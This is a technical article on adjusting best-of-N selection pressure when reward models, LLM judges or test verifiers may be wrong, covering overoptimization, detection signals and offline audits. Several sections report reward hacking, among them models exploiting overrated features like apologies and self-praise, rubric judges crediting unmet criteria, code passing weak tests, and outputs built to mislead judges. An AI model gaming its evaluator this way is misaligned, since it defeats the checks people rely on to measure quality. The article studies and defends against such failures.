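# Adjusting optimization pressure at runtime according to evaluator reliability

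## Choosing outputs with an evaluator that can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) writes text by sampling, so asking it the same question several times yields different answers. Many AI systems draw a number of candidate answers, score each with a second program, and return the one that scores highest. This often improves results without changing the model's weights. But a bad answer that happens to get a high score will beat better ones, and each extra candidate is another chance for such an answer to turn up. Adjusting optimization pressure at runtime means detecting when the scores are less reliable for a particular input, and then selecting less aggressively.

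The base model writes the candidates, and the evaluator scores them. Each score is a proxy score, which stands in for true reward, the quality one wants, such as correctness or what a person would prefer on reflection. Nobody observes true reward while the system is running.

Evaluators come in several kinds. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons, by a recipe that Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out. Annotators look at two answers y and y′ to a prompt x and mark the better one. The usual statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that they choose y as

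P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])),

and training adjusts the score r until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so a 5 on one prompt and a 3 on another do not show that the first answer is better. For choosing among answers to one prompt this does no harm, since only their order matters.

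An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. A critic assesses attempts at a task, often the whole run of a software agent. A verifier checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests. In practice, these categories overlap. Version 2.2 of the code editor Cursor added a judge that waits for several coding agents to finish the same task, picks a winner and explains the choice in a comment. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports an early result with a critic, in which an agent's score on a benchmark of real software issues rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

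All of these are versions of best-of-N, which draws N candidates independently from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Here is an invented case with N = 4.

| Candidate | True reward | Evaluator's error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 3 |

If best-of-2 draws A and B, it returns B, the best answer in the table, while best-of-4 returns C, the worst. The evaluator's four errors average zero, so measuring its average error on these candidates would not reveal a problem.

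### The winner's curse

A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator greatly overestimates it. Selection favours both, so the winner's score is too high on average even when the evaluator is right on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, gives one standard definition of the curse as the gap between the selected option's estimate and its true mean.

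The gap is easy to calculate in a simple case. If all N candidates are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by the expected maximum of N draws, which is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. If true reward also varies normally between candidates, with standard deviation 1 and independently of the errors, the winner's score is on average 1.46 above the mean for N = 4 and 2.50 above it for N = 16. On average, half of that advantage comes from higher true reward and half from error.

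With real evaluators, much less than half of the measured advantage can be real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small test set. When Hu and Tang scored each batch of rewrites on 16 test items and checked the winner on held-out items, its real advantage over the batch average was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the setting. The selection step is the same as in choosing outputs, though the candidates here are instructions and the evaluator is a short test.

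An overrated winner may still be better than a random candidate. In the second example, true reward keeps rising with N, from 0.73 above the mean to 1.25, though by less than the scores suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent normal errors: each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)) points of true reward. Because that fraction is positive, the winner's curse in this simple form makes the winner fall short of its score, but more selection never lowers the average true reward. More selection can make answers worse only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are occasionally extreme or grow as the outputs become stranger.

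### How hard the selection pushes, and what happens to true reward

Selection pressure is the strength with which a system pushes its outputs toward high proxy scores. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of outputs after selection and the base model's own distribution. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of log(probability after selection / probability under the base model). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

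KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

which comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.24 for N = 512. Pressure therefore grows slowly with N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the right-hand side is only an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 preferred. Selection can at most make the model return 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when N is not too large and each possible output is very improbable, as with long free-form answers. On a yes-or-no question, it can greatly overstate how far selection has shifted the output distribution.

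Gao and colleagues used this measure in the experiment that later work builds on. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used best-of-N and reinforcement learning separately to optimize for the proxy score, and measured the gold scores of the resulting responses. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning updates the generating model's weights.

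Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score, measured as a gain over the base model:

- best-of-N: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true score fell later and more gently. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar effect, so KL cannot be used to compare optimization pressure between the two methods.

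The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If that peak falls at N = 64, N = 4 gives about 69% of the largest possible gain and N = 512 gives about 92%. On this curve, sampling eight times as many outputs as the optimum wastes computing time but reduces quality only slightly. However, the curve is an average over prompts, which could include some where true reward is still rising at N = 512 and others where it fell from the start. The case for adjusting pressure input by input depends on such differences.

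Khalaf and colleagues call the runtime version of this phenomenon inference-time reward hacking. Past some threshold, true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true-reward curve has at most one turning point, so it has four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline.

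A recent follow-up links the useful amount of pressure to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's highest gold score across all N. This peak score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well, but linear growth in M clearly does not fit.

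In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and pM is the number of comparisons that bear on that prompt. Since KL under best-of-N is roughly log N − 1, the useful N grows about in proportion to pM. The theory gives every prompt the same p. If p differs between prompts, as one would expect in deployment, the same reasoning suggests that the safe N differs too.

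### Three reasons a score may be wrong

One reason is extrapolation, where the evaluator had too little training data near this output. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Selecting for high scores makes this worse because it favors unusual outputs. Gao and colleagues expected extrapolation to be the main cause of the fall in their curves. That is an interpretation, and scarce data cannot be the only cause, since larger proxies trained on the same data performed better.

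Another reason is noise in the labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, so they reran the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. Labels can be very noisy even for inputs similar to the training data, if people's preferences differ. Collecting more labels averages out this noise. In the noisy version of the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones, and the results showed the same slow growth with data, with a slightly looser fit.

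The remaining reason is a bias that runs through all the data. If annotators reward confident wording over accuracy, the evaluator learns the same mistake from every comparison, and more comparisons reinforce it. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, showing that averaging over more samples reduces variance but not systematic reward bias. Verifiers can have systematic errors too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from flawed checking code, and describes real-world noise as often systematic. A panel of judges may not help, because the judges may share the bias. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

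Only the first of these is extrapolation, and the difference affects which errors can be caught at runtime. An output far from the training data can, at least in principle, be recognized. Label noise shows up as disagreement between annotators, if someone kept the individual labels. A shared bias may leave no trace, because the output looks familiar and the evaluator confidently gives it a high score that is wrong. The experiment by Gao and colleagues had no label noise and, by construction, no gap between the labels and what people want. They acknowledged the second omission and also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the evaluator, which theirs were not.

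### Detecting unreliability and responding to it

Adjusting selection pressure at runtime has two parts, detection and response. Detection produces a reliability signal, a number available at runtime that is meant to show how far to trust the evaluator on a given input or candidate. Response uses a rule, called the controller, to turn that number into a level of selection pressure. Either part can fail while the other works. The signal may correctly flag a prompt on which the evaluator is unreliable, but selecting less still does harm if the base model's ordinary answers are even worse than the evaluator's pick. A worthless signal may seem to help if the controller lowers the pressure on every input and the old setting was too high.

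Evidence that a method can detect an unreliable evaluator is therefore weak evidence that it adjusts optimization well in response, and vice versa. *RewardUQ* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, tests detection directly by checking whether reward models' uncertainty estimates are accurate and well calibrated. The team observes that most earlier studies adopted one method and looked at downstream results. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) links detection to adjustment by explicitly assuming that some function of the measured uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error. Its uncertainty measure has two components, one for limited data and extrapolation and one for disagreement among annotations. Neither would detect a bias that every annotator shares, so the assumption fails in that case.

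Responses also differ in what they adjust. The simplest approach uses one setting for all inputs. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, finds such a setting from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and needs no runtime signal. A controller can instead choose a setting for each prompt by changing N or the selection sharpness β, which controls how strongly a randomized choice among the candidates favors high scores. At β = 0 the choice is purely random, and at infinite β it always takes the top score. A kind of adjustment that works on individual candidates is to penalize their scores. Coste and colleagues score each candidate with several reward models and rank by the mean score minus λ times the variance, where the penalty weight λ is the same for every input. Acting on a lowered estimate like this is called pessimism.

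The table of four candidates shows why a penalty per candidate cannot replace a setting per prompt. Suppose the system has an uncertainty estimate of 3 for C and 1 for the others, and subtracts it from the scores with λ = 1. C drops to 5, B drops to 6, and the system returns B, the best answer. Now suppose the estimate is 3 for all four because the whole prompt is unfamiliar. Every score falls by the same amount, so the system returns C whatever the value of λ. A per-prompt controller would respond to this second case, and with β = 0 it would pick at random, for an expected true reward of 5.5 compared with 4 for C. In the first case, though, picking at random would do worse than the penalty, which selects B for a true reward of 7.

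## Documented evaluator failures and what a detector could have seen

A controller can act only on what it can measure when the evaluator scores an answer, and different evaluator failures produce very different measurable signs. Some bad outputs look strange. Others look ordinary but have a feature that the evaluator overrates, or pass a check that covers too little. A few are designed to mislead the evaluator.

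Three measurements could in principle reveal an evaluator failure. Disagreement is the spread between several evaluators' scores for the same output. Distance is how far an output is from the outputs used to train or check the evaluator, usually measured on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally. Score shape is the pattern of one evaluator's scores across the candidates for a prompt, such as one candidate scoring far above the rest. A useful measurement has to separate wrongly high scores from deserved ones, which is harder than separating bad answers from average ones because excellent answers are also rare and stand out.

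Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning and applies only in part to runtime selection. Training can make a model often produce outputs that it almost never produced before. Best-of-N can only return outputs that the base model samples, so if the base model produces some type of output with probability p, best-of-N returns that type with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 samples, this upper bound is 0.64% at N = 64. For one that occurs once in 50, it is 8% at N = 4 and 73% at N = 64. The training cases therefore show which errors an evaluator makes, but not how often selection would encounter them. If the base model was already trained against a similar evaluator, p may be high.

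### Outputs far from the training data

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces this failure. The reward model stays fixed while reinforcement learning changes the generating model, so the outputs drift away from the reward model's training data and its errors grow. The paper's remedy, R2M, updates a small part of the reward model throughout training and gives it the generating model's hidden states as extra input. With Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%.

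That result is only indirect evidence that drift was the problem. The updated reward model's accuracy also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out pairs from a standard preference dataset, and those pairs had not drifted. Some of the gain probably came from a better reward model in general.

The base model does not change at runtime, so unfamiliar outputs are more likely to come from unfamiliar prompts. Distance should then be high almost by definition, provided that the hidden states reflect the differences that matter for the evaluation. Disagreement should usually be high too, because training makes reward models with different starting points roughly agree only where they have data. But they can still agree on unfamiliar outputs if they all extend the same trend, such as a learned preference for longer answers.

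The shape of the score distribution is harder to predict. One strange candidate among ordinary ones might score far above or below the rest. If the whole prompt is unfamiliar, the scores may still have a typical spread.

Some evidence also suggests that familiarity affects the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how closely answers resembled the writing of ten language models and correlated this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the writing styles. An unfamiliar style can therefore raise or lower a score, so a large distance from familiar styles does not show that the score is too high.

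### Ordinary outputs with an overrated feature

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reinforcement learning then amplified the apologies until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustrated case and does not report how often it happened or how much apologies raised the score.

An apology is ordinary text and sometimes the right response, so a distance measure would probably miss it. A separate measurement in the same paper gives some reason to hope otherwise. For each of 100 queries, the researchers hand-sorted responses from a model in training into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, then compared the responses' average hidden states. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, averaged 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal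 ones, but 0.45 between the two groups.

The exploiting responses formed a separate cluster, but by then people had already recognized them as exploitative, and reinforcement learning had exaggerated the features that made them so. A single apologetic answer among 16 ordinary candidates may be no farther from the others than an appropriate apology would be.

Reward models also respond to subtler features, such as expressed uncertainty and agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by 22.6% on average. One of the five led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, so this is not just a weakness of old models. They also found that, on questions where the reward models otherwise ranked the right answer first, the models preferred a wrong answer 24%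 to 63% of the time when the user's message suggested it.

An ensemble would catch such errors only if its members had different biases. In length tests by Fein and colleagues, an old reward model favored verbose answers, while several newer ones penalized them, even though the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove length bias. An ensemble of old and new models would therefore disagree about a long answer. Its members would agree about hedging, however, because all five models preferred the direct answer even when it was wrong.

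Evaluators that share training data are more likely to agree on the wrong answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Evaluators favored the exaggerated version in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list structure, which people also liked.

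All four reward models in that study were trained on the same preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Nothing in such data would lead the members of an ensemble to disagree about this slight bias. Adding evaluators from other sources does not reliably solve the problem. The study's three LLM judges, from three different companies, favored flattering answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

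#### What a bonus does to the scores

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the error itself observable by adding a known bias to an LLM judge:

biased score = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a format, a tone and self-praise. In the main runs α was 0.5, which was also the clean score above which they counted an answer as successful. In six of eight training runs, the biased score kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. After the self-praise run, the model scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3% after training without the bias.

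Under this formula, if every candidate has the feature, all scores rise by α and the ranking stays correct. If only a few have it, the scores split into two groups about α apart, and the bonus may decide which candidate wins. The gap therefore appears when the bias can do harm. But a hard question that only a few candidates answer correctly produces the same gap, and in that case the system should return the top scorer.

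On the instruction-following data, training began exploiting the favored words around step 116 and self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, successful answers contained the favored words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones did, and self-praise much less often. Across their six successful runs, Wang and colleagues found that training tended to exploit a feature sooner when it was more strongly associated with real success. The features exploited earliest would presumably be the hardest for a detector to flag, since good answers have them too.

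*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews published evidence on length bias, including two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A detector that flags long answers would also flag many good ones. The paper argues more broadly that correcting one bias redirects optimization toward another, so a detector built from a list of known biases would miss the next one.

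The effect of these biases on best-of-N accuracy is less clear. Fein and colleagues removed the component of the hidden states associated with length and reran best-of-64 on grade-school mathematics problems. Among candidates for the same question, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The tests on pairs deliberately exaggerate one feature, which probably varies much less among candidates sampled for the same question.

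### Programs that pass weak tests

A verifier can apply its check perfectly and still accept a wrong answer if the check is incomplete. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests cover few cases. They sampled programs until one passed the original tests, then ran it against a much larger hidden set. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other faulty programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

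More sampling does not remove this kind of error. Suppose that for a given task a fraction p of samples are correct, a fraction f are wrong but pass, and the tests never reject a correct program. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

p / (p + f),

however many attempts the system may make. With invented numbers, an easy task with p = 0.60 and f = 0.02 gives 97%. A hard task with p = 0.02 and the same f gives 50%.

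Since accepting a wrong program can do harm, Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no answer, and −c to a wrong program that passed. A passing program is then worth returning only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), or 80% for c = 4. With c = 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with no penalty for computation. With c = 0, further sampling does no harm.

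The wrong programs look like ordinary code, so distance should not reveal them, and test results cannot distinguish between two programs that both pass. But the number of failures before the first pass is informative. In the invented example, only 0.8% of the easy tasks remain unsolved after five failed attempts, compared with 82% of the hard ones, so a program that first passes on the sixth attempt is more suspect. Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in real data, where the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference they could not explain.

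A low pass rate can also come from faulty tests, which would make correct answers look suspicious. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated sampling, reports that software tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

Disagreement between different kinds of checks is a more promising signal. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the original tests followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct programs did, on every measure and for every model they tried. An evaluator that reads the code might therefore rate these programs lower than the tests did, although an average difference in style is weak evidence about any one program.

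*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared LLM judges with unit tests and found that they select partly different solutions. Models trained on the judges' selections did about as well as models trained on the tests' selections, and in some settings better. Neither check is reliable enough to decide which solutions are correct when the two disagree.

### Answers that satisfy a rubric

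A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, such as facts that a good answer should mention. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. This can go wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Sonnet's score, which served as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. Constant leniency in GPT-4o mini could not explain this, because it would not make Sonnet's score fall.

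When GPT-4o mini erred, it was almost always by crediting a criterion that the stronger judge rejected. Over the last 200 of the 600 steps, it did this on about 40% of the criteria, and it hardly ever rejected one that the stronger judge accepted. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In a parallel run on science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

This happened during training rather than runtime selection, so no value of N corresponds to step 240, and the original model may rarely write answers like those late templates. The one-sided error still carries over, because best-of-N with the same judge also favors answers that the judge credits too easily. Scoring the answers with the stronger judge as well would have revealed the problem, but that judge costs about 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

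*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

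The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This is a reason to doubt that a second cheap judge would disagree with the first when the first is wrong, though it does not prove that the two judges err on the same answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues' most telling result for disagreement is that the three panel models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed. The panel compared answers from the model trained with the strong judge against answers from the model before training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

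Adding judges who read the same rubric would therefore have produced more agreement on the wrong answer, but asking one of them to judge without the rubric would have produced a clear conflict. The rubric-free verdict also comes from a language model and may have its own biases, so the conflict is a reason for caution and does not show which answer is better.

One signal in the same study needed no outside judge. The researchers measured how much the trained model's answer probabilities changed when they put the rubric in its prompt. Within each training run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It is an average over 300 prompts. It can indicate when to stop training, but nobody has shown that it can identify which individual answers to distrust.

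### Outputs built to mislead a judge

Some outputs contain material meant to mislead the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against rubric judges began to produce such material. If the output is built to fool one judge, a different kind of judge may well disagree with that judge, but if the process that produced the output also optimized against the detector, all three measurements could look normal.

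### Predicted visibility

These predictions are inferences from the cases above. Each compares the failure with a normal case, in which the top-scoring candidate deserves its score.

| Failure | Disagreement | Distance | Score shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output far from the training data | Usually higher, unless the evaluators extend the same trend | Higher | Unpredictable; can look normal if the whole prompt is unfamiliar |
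| Ordinary output with an overrated feature | Little change if the evaluators share the bias; higher if their biases differ | Little change, unless the feature has become extreme | Possible gap between candidates with and without the feature, which resembles a real difference in quality |
| Output that passes an incomplete check | Little change among judges using the same check; higher against an unlike check | Little change | For tests, many failures before a pass; for rubrics, little change |
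| Output built to mislead a judge | Higher against an unlike judge, unless the output targets both | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

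## Measuring whether and where more selection starts to hurt

Before building anything that reacts to individual inputs, a developer should run an offline audit to find out whether the present setting does any harm. The developer collects prompts like those in deployment, draws a pool of candidates for each from the base model, scores them with the evaluator, and obtains true rewards from thorough tests, reference answers or careful human judgment. The developer can then use each pool to work out what best-of-N would have returned at every N up to the pool's size.

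### True reward by score rank

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the audit replaces each score with its quantile u, the fraction of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Q(u) is the mean true reward of candidates at quantile u. A candidate at quantile u beats N − 1 others with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N candidates can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1). The expected true reward of best-of-N is therefore

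V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

At N = 1 all quantiles count equally. At N = 64 half the weight lies above u = 0.989.

Suppose that true reward rises steadily with score, Q(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u, up to the 98th percentile, and that above it the evaluator is badly fooled and Q is only 0.2. The integral then gives

V(N) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.98^N + 0.4 × N/(N + 1) × 0.98^(N+1).

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 2% | V(N) | V(N) if Q kept rising to the end |
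|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The best setting is N = 5. By N = 16 selection is slightly worse than returning a random answer, and by N = 64 it is much worse. The defect lowers the average true reward of all candidates by only 0.014, and only about 4% of random pairs contain a candidate from the top 2%, so it would hardly change the score on a benchmark that counts correctly ranked pairs.

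Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build an audit on this integral, which they took from earlier work. They also derive the effect of adding one more candidate, which changes the result only if it beats the current leader. The gain or loss depends mostly on how Q changes near u = N/(N + 1). By this rule of thumb, a defect starting at the 98th percentile should matter most around N = 49. In the example, V starts to fall at N = 5 because the drop in Q is so large that even a 10% chance of selecting a candidate from the defective region outweighs the gains elsewhere. The rule indicates where a defect has its full effect, but the damage can begin much earlier.

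Nobody needs to rerun the selection to estimate V. With K labelled candidates for a prompt, let r_j be the true reward of the one with the j-th lowest score. Averaging over every possible draw of N candidates from the pool gives

V(N) = Σ_j r_j × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The four candidates in the first section's table, in rising order of proxy score, have true rewards 5, 6, 7 and 4. The formula gives 5.5 for N = 1, 5.33 for N = 2, 4.75 for N = 3 and 4 for N = 4, so for that prompt any selection does harm on average.

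The audit then averages these curves over prompts. Ranking within each prompt matters because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero. The average can rise up to N = 32 even if selection makes results worse on some prompts, so it can justify a setting for a whole task without showing that the setting suits each prompt.

### One peak or several

If V has a single peak, the best N can be found by increasing N until another candidate stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. A counterexample is a Q that equals 0 up to the median, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. V is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it turns twice. The proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to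 one that changes with N.

Gui and colleagues give the correct condition by proving that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak, and the simple stopping rule finds it. If Q only rises, V never falls. Averaging over prompts can break the condition even when every prompt satisfies it, for instance if easy prompts peak at a small N and hard ones at a large N.

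Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where the slope of V is zero. For best-of-N the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below u = e^(−1/N) and positive above it. A slight increase in N moves weight from the lower region to the upper one, and at the best N the two effects on true reward cancel. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores in a labelled sample to quantiles, replaces the integral with a sum, solves for N numerically and rounds the result. In the worked example, this gives about 4.6, or 5 after rounding. The same approach covers soft best-of-N, which chooses randomly but favors high scores, and Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes N.

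The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so computing V at every N and looking at the whole curve is safer. For best-of-N, this takes almost no extra work once the labels exist.

The labels are the expensive part of the audit. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge or a slower reward model could supply them in a one-time calibration. The audit would then measure agreement with that judge or reward model, so any bias it shares with the evaluator being audited would look like good performance.

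The researchers tested the method in two settings. In the synthetic one, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's score served as the true reward. The proxy reward matched the true reward except at the top of the range, where the researchers reversed the order. As N increased, the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell, as expected, and HedgeTune located the peak. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward.

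The other setting used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from this model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. True reward declined more sharply with flipped labels and with less training data. In some runs it fell from the start, so picking a response at random was best. In others it stayed flat or fell over a wide range of N, then rose at large N. A rule that stops at the first decline would miss this later rise. The tuned settings reached the peak where there was one. The researchers chose those settings using gold scores for the full set of responses, so the experiment shows that good settings existed but is weaker evidence that a small labelled sample would find them.

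### Why the top of the ranking goes bad

As the first section explained, more selection never lowers quality on average when errors are independent and normally distributed. If average quality does fall, the errors must violate at least one of those two conditions.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined one candidate, heavy tails. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They considered the mean true reward of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this mean returns to the base model's mean as the threshold rises to infinity. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true reward has no upper limit, the mean grows without bound.

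Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Light-tailed scores like these suggest light-tailed errors, so heavy tails did not seem to explain the declines that Gao and colleagues had measured. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the errors depended on true reward. In their example, the evaluator is unbiased at every quality level but noisy only for middling outputs, so almost all extreme scores go to middling outputs.

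Gui and colleagues combine both possibilities in one account, which assumes that true reward is bounded. An answer with a very high score is either a good one that the evaluator overrated or a bad one that it overrated even more, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely. For example, suppose half the answers are correct and have a true reward of 1, the rest have a true reward of 0, and the score is the true reward plus an error. Their formulas give the following probabilities that an answer with a given score is correct.

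| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | What happens as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Accuracy keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Accuracy rises and levels off at 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | Accuracy rises, then returns toward 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones | 67% | 14% | Under 0.1% | Accuracy rises briefly, then falls toward 0 |

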